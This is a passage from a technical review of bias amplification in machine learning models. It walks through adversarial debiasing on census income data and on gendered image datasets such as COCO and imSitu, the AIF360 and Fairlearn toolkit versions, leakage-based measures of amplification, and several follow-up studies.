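The gains on the first three datasets show that bias can be reduced without lowering accuracy. But the method barely helped on the artificial data, which Leino and colleagues designed to contain this fault. A standard form of regularization that pushes many weights to zero cut the bias on that data to 5.7, though accuracy fell to 71.4%.

Hiding a protected attribute would not remove this cause, because a model can give too much weight to weakly predictive features even when there is no protected attribute. Adversarial training targets features that reveal the group, so it might suppress weak features that are also proxies, but it does not target the overweighting itself.

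### Too few examples of one group

*BRIDGE the Gap*, the study of English language learners, used eighth graders' short answers from the California Science Test, which human raters had scored 0, 1 or 2. Learners wrote about 14.2% of the answers. On the median test question, only 3.76% of learners' answers earned the top score, so learners' top-scoring answers make up less than 1% of the data. Because training minimizes the average error over all answers, these few have almost no effect on what the model learns about a top answer.

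The study shows exactly how this can widen a gap. For each group, let FP be the share of all its answers that wrongly receive the top score, and FN the share that deserve the top score but do not receive it. The model's top-score rate then differs from the true rate by FP − FN. Subtracting one group from the other gives the amplification:

(FP for other students − FP for learners) + (FN for learners − FN for other students)

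Suppose 10% of learners and 30% of other students deserve the top score. Among learners, the model wrongly gives the top score to 1% and wrongly withholds it from 3%, so 8% receive it. Among other students, it wrongly gives the top score to 4% and wrongly withholds it from 2%, so 32% receive it. The gap between the groups grows from 20 points to 24, even though the model makes fewer errors on learners (4% against 6%). Someone who compared only accuracy might conclude that the model treats learners better.

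To imitate questions with few answers, the researchers trained BERT, a language model, on 1% of the training data for five questions that had about 200,000 answers each. Over ten runs per question, average amplification ranged from 0.73 to 1.56 percentage points, which widened the gap in top scores by 3.4% to 9.0% of its original size. The effect was statistically significant on all five questions, but the experiment does not show how large the effect would be with all the data.

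To supply the missing examples, they had GPT-4o, a large language model, rewrite the content of other students' top answers in the style of learners' writing, and used a second model to discard unconvincing results. Adding 20 of these answers cut amplification from 1.35 points to 0.50 on one question and from 0.97 to −0.14 on another, with little change in accuracy. On a third question, amplification rose slightly, from 1.56 to 1.70, and adding 20 real answers from learners did no better.

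Amplification occurred even though the scoring model never received students' learner status, which could still be inferred from their writing. When a simple classifier compared a learner's answer with another student's answer that had the same score, it correctly identified the learner's answer about 80% of the time. Adversarial training might discourage the model from treating fluent English as evidence of scientific knowledge, but the study did not test this. Hiding learner status also cannot supply the missing examples, and an adversary trying to enforce equal treatment among students who deserve the top score would have very few learners to train on.

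Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025), in *When majority rules, minority loses*, explain why models learn a small group's patterns late in training. They split the model's total loss into a majority part and a much smaller minority part. For almost any setting of the weights, a step that reduces the total loss also reduces the majority's loss, so training first approaches a solution that ignores the minority. The solution that serves both groups is nearby, but the slope toward it is so slight that training takes a long time to reach it. In one experiment with a 3% minority, the weights of the two solutions differed by only 0.6%, but moving from one to the other took 469 passes through the data.

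They also measured the delay on the Adult census data, defining the minority as high-income women, who made up 3% of the training set. After overall accuracy reached 90%, the model needed 416% more training before its accuracy on this group reached 90%. On CIFAR-10, with one category cut to 1% of its normal size, the extra training ranged from 145% for the largest network to 450% for the smallest. A developer who stops when overall accuracy looks good may therefore stop before the model has learned the minority's patterns. None of these models used group labels in training, so hiding the labels would not have prevented the delay.

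### One model for groups that differ

Hiding the group from a classifier can be part of the problem. Say that, among people with the same recorded features, 40% of group A and 60% of group B have the outcome. If a dataset has equal numbers of such people from each group, their overall rate is 50%. If 60% of them come from A, the rate falls to 48%, and a classifier without access to the group predicts that none of them have the outcome, although most of those in B do. A classifier given the group could avoid this error. *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance* (2026) proves more generally that, under certain conditions, unequal group sizes create a gap in predictions even if nothing changes within either group, and that this gap grows at least in proportion to the imbalance.

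*An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* measures amplification by dividing the groups' error gap under a shared model by their gap under separate models, so a ratio above 1 counts as amplification. The theory describes ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large weights, applied to randomly projected features. The size of the projection stands in for the size of a neural network. Each group has its own spread of features, true relationship between features and outcome, and amount of label noise. To solve the model exactly, the theory assumes that features follow bell curves, that the two groups' features vary along the same underlying directions, and that the numbers of examples, features and parameters are very large.

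Its predictions about regularization depend on model size. With very strong regularization, the ratio is close to 1. As regularization weakens, the ratio generally rises above 1 in models with more parameters than training examples, and falls below 1 in smaller models. When the two counts are close, the ratio first falls and then rises, so an intermediate strength can be best. Longer training acts like weaker regularization.

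The theory predicts amplification even when the groups are the same size and group membership does not help predict the outcome. It also covers a case where one group makes up 90% of the data and the smaller group has additional relevant features that do not vary in the larger one. In that case, the smaller group's error can peak at particular model sizes, and the gap between the groups may persist however large the model becomes.

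Simulations matched these predictions closely. In a more realistic test, the researchers colored handwritten digits red or green and gave wrong labels to 5% of the red ones and 25% of the green ones. The theory predicted that sharing a model would reduce the gap, because the green digits would benefit from the cleaner red labels, and a neural network trained on the digits showed this reduction.

The prediction about training time seems to conflict with Bachoc and colleagues' recommendation to use larger networks and train them longer. But they mostly measured accuracy on the training data, while the theory concerns errors on new data. A large model can learn its training examples perfectly and still do badly on new ones, so developers need to check its performance on each group using held-out data before deciding how long to train.

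The shared model in this theory never receives the group label, and hiding proxies for the label too would not let one set of weights fit two different relationships. Jain and colleagues reach a similar result for groups with identical averages, where an example's position does not indicate its group. Their classifier at first learns faster on the group with more variable features, but may later favor the other group if that group is large enough. They observed such reversals in neural networks too, so a bias measurement taken partway through training can misidentify which group the final model favors.

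## Predicting income from census records: the adversarial method step by step

Adversarial debiasing should work best where a model relies on group membership itself. Zhang and colleagues tested it on such a case, using US census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, with sex as the protected attribute. Their version has a mathematical guarantee and is available in two well-known open-source toolkits, AIF360 and Fairlearn.

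### The update rule

The adversary receives the prediction, and also the true outcome if the criterion is equalized odds. The prediction is a probability, such as 0.6, because gradients cannot pass back through a yes-or-no decision.

After each batch of examples, the predictor subtracts a small multiple (the step size) of the following from its weights:

g − proj_h(g) − λh

Here g is the gradient of the predictor's loss L_P and h is the gradient of the adversary's loss L_A, both with respect to the predictor's weights. The three terms do different jobs:

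- **g** makes the predictions more accurate.
- **proj_h(g)** is the part of g that lies along h. Removing it leaves only changes that neither help nor hurt the adversary.
- **λh** is the penalty weight times the adversary's gradient. Its minus sign makes the step raise the adversary's loss. Without this term the predictor would never work against the adversary, and the randomness of the batches would probably lead it to help.

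A small example shows why the projection matters. Suppose the predictor has two weights, with g = (3, 4), h = (1, 0), λ = 1 and a step size of 0.01. Without the projection, the rule gives (3, 4) − (1, 0) = (2, 4). The first weight falls by 0.02, which lowers the adversary's loss by about 0.02, so the step makes the group easier to predict despite the penalty. The projection of g onto h is (3, 0), and subtracting it as well gives (−1, 4). The first weight now rises by 0.01, which raises the adversary's loss by about 0.01. The predictor's loss still falls, but by about 0.13 instead of 0.22.

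The projection also changes where training can stop. Without it, training can stop where g = λh, even if the predictions still reveal something about the group. With it, the update is zero only if h is zero, at which point no small change to the predictor would make the adversary's task harder. In theory this holds for any positive penalty weight, but the choice of weight still matters in practice because training may never reach such a point. Zhang and colleagues used Adam, a common training method that rescales the step for each model weight, so their steps follow the rule only approximately.

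### A negative weight on the protected attribute

Zhang and colleagues' artificial dataset also shows how debiasing affects amplification. Each example has two noisy measurements of the same quantity, u and w, and the outcome is positive when w is above zero. The ordinary model's score is 0.7u + 0.7r, where r is the group's contribution to u. The debiased model subtracts that contribution, and its score is 0.6u − 0.6r + 0.6. Both models predict a positive outcome when the score is above zero. These scores give the following rates in two groups of equal size.

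| | r = 0 | r = 1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome is positive | 50% | 76% | 26 points |
| Ordinary model predicts positive | 50% | 92% | 42 points |
| Debiased model predicts positive | 76% | 76% | 0 points |

The ordinary model amplifies the bias by 16 points. The debiased model removes those 16 points and the 26 inherited from the data. Accuracy falls from about 72% to 69%, and the debiased model predicts a positive outcome for 76% of the group in which only 50% have one.

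Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for fair machine learning*, found similar offsetting in the census data. They trained an adversarial correction for demographic parity and calculated how much each feature contributed to the remaining gap between men and women. The effects of sex and of the "relationship" column, whose values include "husband" and "wife", almost exactly canceled those of marital status and the other features.

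The protected attribute can also be a continuous quantity. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to complete analogies such as "he is to she as doctor is to what?", using vectors (lists of numbers) that represent words. The protected attribute was how far the answer pointed in a "gender direction". The model could learn one direction to remove from its answers. The match between this learned direction and the gender direction was 0.08 without the adversary and 0.55 with it, where 1 is a complete match. With the adversary, the top answers changed from "nurse", "nanny" and "fiancée" to "nurse", "obstetrician" and "pediatrician". "Nurse" stayed first because it was already the closest word to "doctor" in these vectors.

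### What the guarantee requires

Zhang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a predictor that finishes training satisfies the chosen fairness criterion. They first show that the adversary gains nothing from the prediction, which requires four assumptions:

- **Shape of the loss.** L_A is convex in the adversary's weights, like a bowl, so moving downhill leads to the lowest point. It is concave in the predictor's weights, like an upside-down bowl.
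- **An uninformative predictor.** Some setting of the predictor's weights gives everyone the same prediction.
- **An adversary that ignores the prediction.** Some setting of the adversary's weights does this while making the best use of any other information.
- **Convergence.** Both models stop changing.

Once training has converged, the adversary's loss is no higher than it would be if the adversary ignored the prediction, because otherwise the adversary would still be moving toward ignoring it. The loss is also no lower than the best an adversary can achieve with uninformative predictions, because otherwise the predictor would still be moving toward giving everyone the same answer. These two limits are equal, so the prediction gives the adversary no advantage.

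The step from there to fairness also assumes that the adversary is optimal and would use any link between prediction and group. If such an adversary gains nothing from the predictions, no link remains. In the census test data, an adversary given only the fact that two thirds of the people were men would have a loss of 0.64. Adding everyone's true income would lower the loss to 0.61, because men are 85% of the high earners. Equalized odds holds if adding the predictions as well cannot lower an optimal adversary's loss below 0.61.

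Neural networks easily meet the assumptions about an uninformative predictor and an adversary that ignores the prediction, but they generally violate the one about the shape of the loss. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and argue that no proof would work without that assumption. A network can therefore get stuck at a poor solution. Training may also fail to converge, because each model keeps changing the problem the other has to solve.

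Real adversaries are also weaker than the optimal one assumed in the proof. If the adversary can learn only linear relationships, the guarantee covers only linear links between prediction and group. The guarantee also applies to the whole population, while the adversary learns from a limited sample. The proof shows why the method can work, but developers still have to measure each trained model's error rates.

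### The census experiment

The predictor in the Adult experiment was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the total to a probability. It had no hidden layers, so the experiment was an easier test of adversarial training than most neural networks would be. The inputs included age, education, occupation, marital status and sex. Zhang and colleagues chose equalized odds as the fairness criterion.

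Equalized odds concerns the final decision, but the adversary receives a probability p. The adversary therefore first sharpens it:

s = σ((1 + |c|) × σ⁻¹(p))

The function σ turns a score into a probability, and σ⁻¹ does the reverse. The adversary learns the value of c. If c is 19, a probability of 0.6 becomes 0.9997 and one of 0.4 becomes 0.0003, so both are close to a definite yes or no. Adding 1 to |c| prevents the adversary from discarding the prediction by setting the multiplier to zero. The adversary then estimates the person's sex from a weighted sum of s, s × y and s × (1 − y), where y is the true outcome.

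Zhang and colleagues considered this adversary powerful enough to detect any departure from equalized odds. However, all three terms are close to zero whenever the sharpened prediction is "low earner", so the adversary's output is nearly the same whether or not the person is really a high earner. An optimal adversary would distinguish the two cases, because men are 61% of the low earners the debiased model classified correctly and 84% of the high earners it misclassified.

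The test set contained 5,421 women and 10,860 men. Zhang and colleagues trained the model once without the adversary and once with it.

| | Women, plain | Women, debiased | Men, plain | Men, debiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low earners predicted low | 4,711 | 4,518 | 6,907 | 7,071 |
| Low earners predicted high | 120 | 313 | 697 | 533 |
| High earners predicted low | 265 | 263 | 1,194 | 1,416 |
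| High earners predicted high | 325 | 327 | 2,062 | 1,840 |
| False positive rate | 0.0248 | 0.0647 | 0.0917 | 0.0701 |
| False negative rate | 0.4492 | 0.4458 | 0.3667 | 0.4349 |
| Accuracy | 92.9% | 89.4% | 82.6% | 82.1% |

Overall accuracy fell only from 86.0% to 84.5%. The gap in false positive rates shrank from 6.7 percentage points to 0.5, and the gap in false negative rates from 8.3 to 1.1.

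High-earning women gained almost nothing, since the debiased model identified 327 of them instead of 325. The gap in false negatives closed because the model missed 222 more high-earning men. Making one group worse off in this way would be harder to defend in medical diagnosis. Among low earners, the false positive rate more than doubled for women and fell for men. That would benefit women if a high prediction led to a loan offer, but harm them if it led to a tax audit. Women account for 191 of the 249 additional errors, although they are a third of the people.

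The remaining gaps were not statistically significant, with p-values of 0.25 for false positives and 0.62 for false negatives. This is limited evidence of equality because the test set has only 590 high-earning women. The data are compatible with a false negative rate from about 3 percentage points lower for women than for men to 5 points higher. Each kind of model was also trained only once, so it is unclear how much the results vary between runs.

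Still, the error rates came much closer together than in an earlier adversarial experiment by Beutel and colleagues on the same data. Zhang and colleagues quote figures from that experiment showing that the gap in false positive rates grew from 6.8 to 14.7 points, while the gap in false negative rates shrank from 11.8 to 7.0.

### Whether the plain model amplified bias

Zhang and colleagues did not measure amplification, but their published counts are enough to calculate it, with the test labels as the standard.

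| | Labels | Plain model | Debiased model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women who are high earners | 10.9% | 8.2% | 11.8% |
| Men who are high earners | 30.0% | 25.4% | 21.9% |
| Gap (men minus women) | 19.1 points | 17.2 points | 10.0 points |
| Ratio (men to women) | 2.75 | 3.09 | 1.85 |
| Men's share of high earners | 84.7% | 86.1% | 78.8% |

Zhao and colleagues' original bias score uses men's share of the high earners. That share rises by 1.5 points in the plain model, so by this measure the model amplified bias. The ratio of men's rate to women's also rises. But the gap between the rates shrinks, and the directional score from attribute to task, which depends on changes in those rates, is about −1 point. By these two measures, the plain model reduced bias.

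The measures give different results because the plain model predicts the more common class too often, so it predicts too few high earners of both sexes, 3,204 instead of 3,846. It predicts 25% fewer high-earning women than there are, and 15% fewer high-earning men. Men's rate still falls by more percentage points because their true rate is higher. The model therefore amplifies bias as measured by the makeup of the group predicted to earn more, but not as measured by the difference between men's and women's chances of being in that group.

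The debiased model is below the labels on all three measures. With a true positive rate of about 56% and a false positive rate of about 7%, exact equalized odds alone would shrink the gap to 9.4 points, close to the actual 10.0. Much of the reduction therefore comes from the high earners the model misses. The labels are people's recorded incomes, so the debiased model also understates a real difference in earnings.

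### Tuning and repeated runs

At first, training got stuck at poor solutions, and the resulting models were often closer to demographic parity than to equalized odds. Zhang and colleagues improved the results by setting the penalty weight to √t, where t is the number of training steps so far. They also shrank the predictor's step size in proportion to 1/t to keep training from diverging. The penalty weight times the step size falls in proportion to 1/√t, so the adversary's effect on the predictor's weights shrinks even as the penalty weight grows. After 10,000 steps, the penalty weight is 100 and the step size is a ten-thousandth of its starting value.

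"Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning" calls adversarial training "hard to get right and often touchy", because the wrong settings quickly make it diverge. Begley and colleagues wrote their own version and tried many settings on the census data. With an equalized-odds gap of at most 0.02, their best model was 84.33% accurate, close to the original result. When they required a gap of at most 0.01, accuracy dropped to 75.43% because the only models that qualified gave everyone the same prediction. These are the best results on the test set, so a typical run would do worse.

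Begley and colleagues got steadier results by training an ordinary model first, freezing it, and then using the adversary to train only a correction to its output. The correction starts from a model that is already accurate, and this version still reached 83.53% accuracy with a gap of 0.01.

Britain's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) also wrote its own version of the adversarial method. For demographic parity, the gap fell from 0.193 to 0.025 and accuracy fell from 85.3% to 83.4%. For equalized odds, the gap fell only from 0.128 to 0.094, while simply deleting the sex column reduced it to 0.074. CDEI blamed unstable training, but it had turned the penalty on suddenly after a warm-up period instead of raising it gradually, so this result may understate what the method can do.

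### The AIF360 and Fairlearn versions

AIF360 is a toolkit from IBM. In October 2026, its newest release on PyPI, the main index of Python software, was version 0.6.1, which piwheels' *aif360* dates to April 2024. The toolkit's predictor is a network with one hidden layer, with 200 units by default. The penalty weight stays at 0.1 unless the user chooses another value or switches to the growing schedule.

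In the source code of an older release of AIF360, this version's adversary receives both the predictions and the true outcomes, as in Zhang and colleagues' design for equalized odds. The documentation, however, describes an adversary that works from the predictions, which suggests demographic parity. *BiMi Sheets* (Defrance, Bied and colleagues, 2025), a set of information sheets on bias remedies, classifies it that way, and CDEI wrote that it can handle only demographic parity. A developer who wanted equal rates of positive predictions could therefore be using a method that allows them to differ.

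The code also applies the projection separately to each layer's weights and offsets, rather than to all the predictor's weights at once. This still prevents the predictor's own learning from helping the adversary, but it generally discards more of what would make the predictions accurate.

Fairlearn, a toolkit from Microsoft, is more up to date. Its newest version, 0.14.0, came out in June 2026, according to piwheels' *fairlearn*, but the draft change list in Fairlearn's *v0.14.0* includes nothing on the adversarial method. Users can supply their own networks and choose demographic parity or equalized odds. The defaults are demographic parity, a penalty weight of 1 and a single pass through the data.

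Those defaults do badly on the census records. In Fairlearn's *Basics & Model Specification of AdversarialFairness*, the trained model predicts that 2% of women and 52% of men are high earners. This 49-point gap is more than twice the gap in the labels, so the model amplified bias by any of the measures above. The example doesn't include a run without the adversary, so the cause could be the adversary or the short training. Fairlearn warns that users may not get good results on the first attempt.

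A second example, Fairlearn's *AdversarialFairness Fine Tuning*, increases the penalty weight and shrinks the step size during training, and stops early once the results look acceptable. The gap falls to 3.3 points, and accuracy is 80.6%. But the model gets close to demographic parity mostly by predicting high earnings for very few people, only 7% of women and 10% of men, compared with 11% and 30% in the labels.

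Fairlearn's user guide *Adversarial Mitigation* shows results from nearly identical code run with the same random seed. In that run, the model predicts high earnings for 26% of women and 13% of men, which reverses the gap. Accuracy is 80.1%, almost the same as in the other run, so a developer who checked only accuracy would not notice the difference.

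## Photographs balanced by gender: the direct test of adversarial training against amplification

The census model received sex as an input and could subtract its effect, but a photograph contains only proxies for sex, such as clothes and surroundings. *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) is the most direct test of adversarial training against amplification in this setting. It again used COCO and imSitu, but most of its models predicted only the objects or the activity, as most real products would. The original bias score counts a model's own gender predictions, so these models required a different measure.

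### Measuring amplification by leakage

Someone who sees only the list of objects in a photograph can often guess the person's gender, because some objects appear more with men and others more with women. Wang and colleagues turn this into a measurement. They train an attacker, f, to predict gender g from the correct labels Y, and a second attacker to predict it from the model's outputs Ŷ:

- Dataset leakage = share of images for which f(Y) = g
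- Model leakage = share of images for which f(Ŷ) = g

Each attacker trains and is tested on equal numbers of men and women, so guessing gives 50%.

The two numbers are not directly comparable, because a model makes mistakes and the correct labels contain none. Random mistakes blur the link between objects and gender, so an inaccurate model could strengthen that link and still leak little. Wang and colleagues therefore flip correct labels at random until they are only as accurate as the model. With r(Y, a) for labels degraded to accuracy a, amplification is:

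Δ = [share for which f(Ŷ) = g] − [share for which f(r(Y, a)) = g]

Accuracy here means F1, which combines the share of predicted labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that the model finds. On COCO, the attacker recovered gender from the correct labels 67.72% of the time, and from labels degraded to the model's F1 of 53.75, 60.53% of the time. It recovered gender from the model's outputs 70.46% of the time, so amplification was 9.93 points. Without the adjustment for accuracy, it would have been only 2.74 points.

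Leakage does not measure which gender a model links to an activity, so a model that linked cooking to men as strongly as the data link it to women would leak just as much.

### Balancing the data did not help

The obvious remedy is to train on pictures in which every object or activity appears equally often with men and women. This was easy for imSitu because each picture has one activity, so Wang and colleagues could drop surplus pictures of men or women. COCO pictures contain several objects, so they repeatedly removed pictures until no object appeared more than 1.08 times as often with one gender as with the other.

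| | Images | Dataset leakage | Model leakage | Amplification | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, original | 22,826 | 67.72% | 70.46% | 9.93 | 53.75 |
| COCO, balanced | 6,156 | 53.15% | 63.22% | 10.37 | 42.89 |
| imSitu, original | 24,301 | 68.26% | 76.93% | 20.47 | 40.11 |
| imSitu, balanced | 14,684 | 53.99% | 74.83% | 21.63 | 33.94 |

After balancing, the correct labels carried almost no information about gender, but amplification was slightly higher than before. Looser limits, which allowed gender ratios of up to 2 or 3, also made little difference. Balancing lowered the model's total leakage on COCO by about seven points, so it removed some inherited bias. But it also discarded almost three quarters of the COCO pictures. Because having too little data can also cause amplification, the experiment does not isolate the effect of balance.

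Wang and colleagues' explanation is that pictures contain many unlabeled things. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of men and women cooking, and children often appear in the cooking scenes but are not labeled. The model may learn to treat a child as evidence of cooking. If children appear with women more often than with men across the whole dataset, the model will then predict cooking too often for women.

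Combinations of labeled objects cannot account for the result here, even though models in *Men Also Do Laundry* shifted the gender ratios of object combinations after training on COCO with each individual object balanced. An imSitu picture has only one activity label, and on COCO the attacker was given the whole list of objects and still predicted gender correctly only 53% of the time.

Hirota, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *Resampled Datasets Are Not Enough*, equalized the unlabeled surroundings as well. They erased the person from each COCO training picture and had an image generator paint in a man and, separately, a woman, so that every kitchen or sports field appeared with both. They made 30 versions for each gender and kept the one that best preserved the objects and colors and matched the description. With a standard network, ResNet-50, leakage on real test pictures fell from 13.4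 to 7.5, and accuracy hardly changed. Discarding pictures to balance the labels lowered leakage only to 12.2 and cost much more accuracy. (Their score weights each correct guess by the attacker's confidence, so the numbers are not comparable with Wang and colleagues'.)

This supports the explanation based on unlabeled cues, though over half the leakage remained. New cues can also arise easily. When Hirota and colleagues kept the real pictures alongside the painted ones instead of replacing them, models learned to associate traces of the painting process with women.

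### An adversary at three depths

If nobody can list all the cues, an adversary might still find them, because it needs only gender labels. Wang and colleagues used the loss described earlier, in which the predictor gains when the adversary fails. They first trained the object or activity classifier, then trained the adversary alone until its gradients were useful, and only then set the two against each other. They tried three positions in a ResNet-50:

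- **At the image.** A separate network produces a mask that dims parts of the picture before the classifier receives it. An extra term in the loss penalizes changes to the picture, so the mask has to be selective.
- **At the fourth block of layers.** The adversary reads features from partway through the network, which still record where things are in the picture.
- **At the fifth and last block.** The adversary reads the features just before the final classification.

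They compared these with cruder ways of hiding people. Some of the cruder methods required outlines or boxes that annotators had drawn by hand, and imSitu has no outlines.

| | COCO amplification | COCO F1 | imSitu amplification | imSitu F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 9.93 | 53.75 | 20.47 | 40.11 |
| Faces blacked out | 9.29 | 51.81 | 19.78 | 37.29 |
| People blurred | 8.20 | 50.26 | not tested | not tested |
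| People blacked out along their outlines | 5.96 | 48.72 | not tested | not tested |
| Boxes around people blacked out | 5.29 | 41.81 | 10.08 | 22.75 |
| Adversary at the image | 8.02 | 52.82 | 15.49 | 36.88 |
| Adversary at the fourth block | 6.54 | 51.08 | 16.24 | 38.35 |
| Adversary at the last block | 4.57 | 52.54 | 6.63 | 37.85 |
| Balanced data, no adversary | 10.37 | 42.89 | 21.63 | 33.94 |
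| Balanced data, adversary at the last block | 2.51 | 38.98 | 4.64 | 30.37 |

The adversary at the last block cut amplification by about 54% on COCO and 68% on imSitu, and lowered F1 by 1.21 and 2.26 points respectively. The drop in F1 was spread fairly evenly across objects and activities. Blacking out the whole box around each person cut amplification nearly as much on COCO but lowered F1 ten times as much, since the box often contains the object as well as the person.

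The most demanding comparison is with random noise, which also hides gender when added to a network's features, but does so by making the network worse at everything. Wang and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise and plotted amplification against F1. Only the adversarial models consistently did better than noise, so a developer could have matched the results of blurring or blacking out people by adding noise instead.

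RBA, which corrects gender ratios across a whole test set, did not reduce amplification by this measure. On a model that predicts objects and gender together, amplification was 12.85 without RBA and 13.15 with it, while adversarial training reduced it to 4.81. Correcting the overall ratios does not necessarily make gender harder to infer from the labels of a single picture.

Adversarial training left some gender information in the models. On the original COCO data, an attacker could still recover gender 64.92% of the time. Labels with random errors would have given 60.35%, so most of the remaining leakage was inherited from the data. On balanced COCO, the attacker's accuracy fell to 54.91%, close to chance. But F1 there was almost 15 points below the original model's, mostly because pictures had been discarded to balance the dataset.

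### What the leakage scores can miss

Measured leakage is a lower bound, because a better attacker might recover gender more often. When Wang and colleagues varied the attacker's size and training data, the estimates stayed between 68.5% and 71.0%, but they ran this check on the original COCO model. A model trained to defeat one kind of network might hide gender from similar attackers but not from others. Amplification is also a difference between two such estimates, so a weak attacker can make it too high or too low.

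Another problem with the comparison is that the attacker received raw scores from the model, such as a score for each of the 80 or so objects, but only yes-or-no labels from the dataset. Raw scores carry more information. A model might give "oven" a slightly higher score whenever a woman is present without ever changing its yes-or-no answer, and this would count as leakage.

Tokas and colleagues later built a balanced imSitu set of 14,600 pictures using Wang and colleagues' gender annotations and trained nine networks on it. Leakage amplification was practically zero for all nine, whereas Wang and colleagues had found 21.63 points. This may be because gender affected the raw scores far more than the final answers.

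Tokas and colleagues conclude instead that leakage amplification is a poor measure. They ranked the nine networks by how strongly the concept of a man or a woman influenced the predicted activity. Their directional measure, DPA, reproduced this ranking exactly on the balanced data, and leakage amplification did not. But the DPA scores were tiny too, at most about 0.003 on a scale from −1 to 1. Tokas and colleagues also object that leakage amplification counts absolute changes. A rise in bias from 0 to 0.05 gets the same score as a rise from 0.90 to 0.95, although in the first case the model introduced a bias that the data did not have.

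### Repeat tests of the adversary

Hirota and colleagues compared Wang and colleagues' adversary with other methods on COCO, using three networks and averaging five training runs for each. They measured accuracy by mean average precision (mAP), which summarizes how well a model ranks pictures that contain an object above those that don't.

| Network | Leakage before | Leakage after | mAP before | mAP after |
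|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 13.4 | 3.3 | 66.4 | 63.3 |
| Swin-T | 14.3 | 4.4 | 72.8 | 67.8 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 18.2 | 4.7 | 76.3 | 69.6 |

The adversary gave the lowest leakage of any method tested, so the main result holds up. But it reduced accuracy more than in the original experiment, and the loss was larger for more accurate networks. On a second dataset, OpenImages, leakage fell by roughly half and mAP by about five points. Hirota and colleagues suspect that the adversary removes information about objects along with gender.

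Tong, Salaun and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller effect in *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification*. They used Wang and colleagues' measure and features from CLIP, a network already trained on 400 million captioned pictures. On imSitu, adversarial debiasing lowered amplification only from 8.68 to 7.21 points, and accuracy from 44.10% to 42.83%. The effect was probably smaller because they applied debiasing only to the step that predicts the activity from CLIP's features, and not to the layers that produce those features. When CLIP named activities without any training on imSitu, its amplification was already 7.12 points, so much of the bias seems to have been present before that training.

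The study also tested models that first score a picture for readable concepts, such as "a stove" or "a necktie", and then predict the activity from those scores. Deleting the 46 concepts that a language model rated most gendered and then retraining brought no improvement, apparently because the retrained model recovered the same information from the other concepts. Keeping only each picture's strongest concepts and adding an adversary worked better, with amplification of 6.29 and accuracy of 42.69%.

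Adversarial training looks less effective under measures that count final labels. *Men Also Do Laundry* tested the adversary on models that predict gender together with objects or activities. With scores multiplied by 100, the directional score from object to gender rose from 2.2 to 7.0 on COCO, and the corresponding score on imSitu rose from −0.3 to 0.6. These increases may be due more to the setup than to the adversary, since masking the people, as described earlier, also raised this score. In the other direction, from gender to object or activity, the scores were within 0.1 of zero with and without the adversary. For a product that never predicts gender, only this second direction matters, and it had almost no amplification to reduce.

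So the adversary reliably lowers leakage when it can reshape the network's features. Whether users would see less stereotyped labels is much less certain.

*Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition* found that adversarial training increased bias on color and grayscale pictures. It repeated the comparison on photographs of celebrities, in which the models had to recognize attributes such as smiling. On average, 80% of the people with a given attribute were of one gender. Here "amplification" means the original bias score.

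| | mAP | Amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.7 | 0.010 |
| Adversarial training | 71.9 | 0.019 |
| Separate classifiers for men and women | 76.3 | −0.035 |
| Oversampling | 77.6 | −0.061 |

The separate classifiers share one set of features, and the model adds up their scores at the end, so it does not need to know anyone's gender in use. Oversampling shows the rarer combinations of gender and attribute more often during training. Both are simpler than an adversary, and both improved accuracy as well as bias. (The accuracy measure gives men and women equal weight, which rewards models that ignore gender.)

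The study attributes the adversary's failure to proxies for gender that are also needed for the task, such as the job "nurse" on a loan application. But the test was not very favorable to the adversary. The researchers chose the most accurate version among those that lowered a gender classifier's accuracy by at least 1%, so the chosen version may have hidden very little information about gender. They also used a different form of adversarial loss from Wang and colleagues', and trained each model on these photographs only once.

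Oversampling's success does not necessarily contradict the finding that balanced data are not enough, because the two studies balanced their data differently and measured different things. One repeated pictures and the other discarded them. The original bias score would not detect the hidden traces of gender that an attacker can find.

### Gender cues all over the picture

*Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets* (Meister, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gives a sense of how much an adversary would have to remove. It reports how well trained classifiers could tell pictures of men from pictures of women as more and more of each picture was deleted. The measure is AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random picture of one gender above a random picture of the other, so guessing would score 50%. These are the results for COCO.

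| What the classifier received | AUC |
|---|---|
| The whole picture | 93.4% |
| The picture with the person blacked out along the outline | 79.6% |
| Only a list of the labeled objects | 75.4% |
| The picture with a box around the person blacked out | 70.8% |
| Only the positions of 17 points on the body | 64.8% |
| Only the size and position of the box | 58.0% |
| Only the average color of the picture | 58.0% |

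Average color predicts gender because many of the men are on grassy sports fields, while many of the women appear close up. Women also fill more of the frame, 18% on average against 13% for men. A classifier trained on COCO still did better than chance on OpenImages, even with the people blacked out, so the cues are not limited to one dataset.

Meister and colleagues then retrained Wang and colleagues' image-level adversary and found that 76.8% of the pixels it erased were in the background. They conclude that removing gender from such datasets is largely infeasible because it also removes things the classifier needs. They recommend methods that explicitly take group membership into account.

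The 76.8% figure is less damaging than it seems, because people fill well under a fifth of a typical picture and erasing pixels at random would have hit the background even more often. The image-level adversary was also the weakest of the three on COCO. Ending amplification requires only that the model leak no more about gender than its training labels would at the same accuracy, not that every trace of gender be removed. Meister and colleagues' evidence counts most heavily against demographic parity.

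### Independence given the label

Wang and colleagues' adversarial training aims to remove all gender information, because the adversary never receives the correct labels. This training would penalize even a perfect COCO classifier, since an attacker could recover gender from the correct labels 67.72% of the time.

Reimers, Bodesheim and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Learning an Unbiased Classifier from Biased Data via Conditional Adversarial Debiasing*, argue that this is the wrong target. Their example is a classifier for cats and dogs trained on pictures of mostly light-furred dogs and dark-furred cats. Fur color should be irrelevant, but even a classifier that ignores it will predict "dog" more often for light-furred animals, because most of them in these pictures are dogs. They propose requiring independence only among pictures with the same correct label. Applied to a model's predictions,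 this requirement is equalized odds rather than demographic parity.

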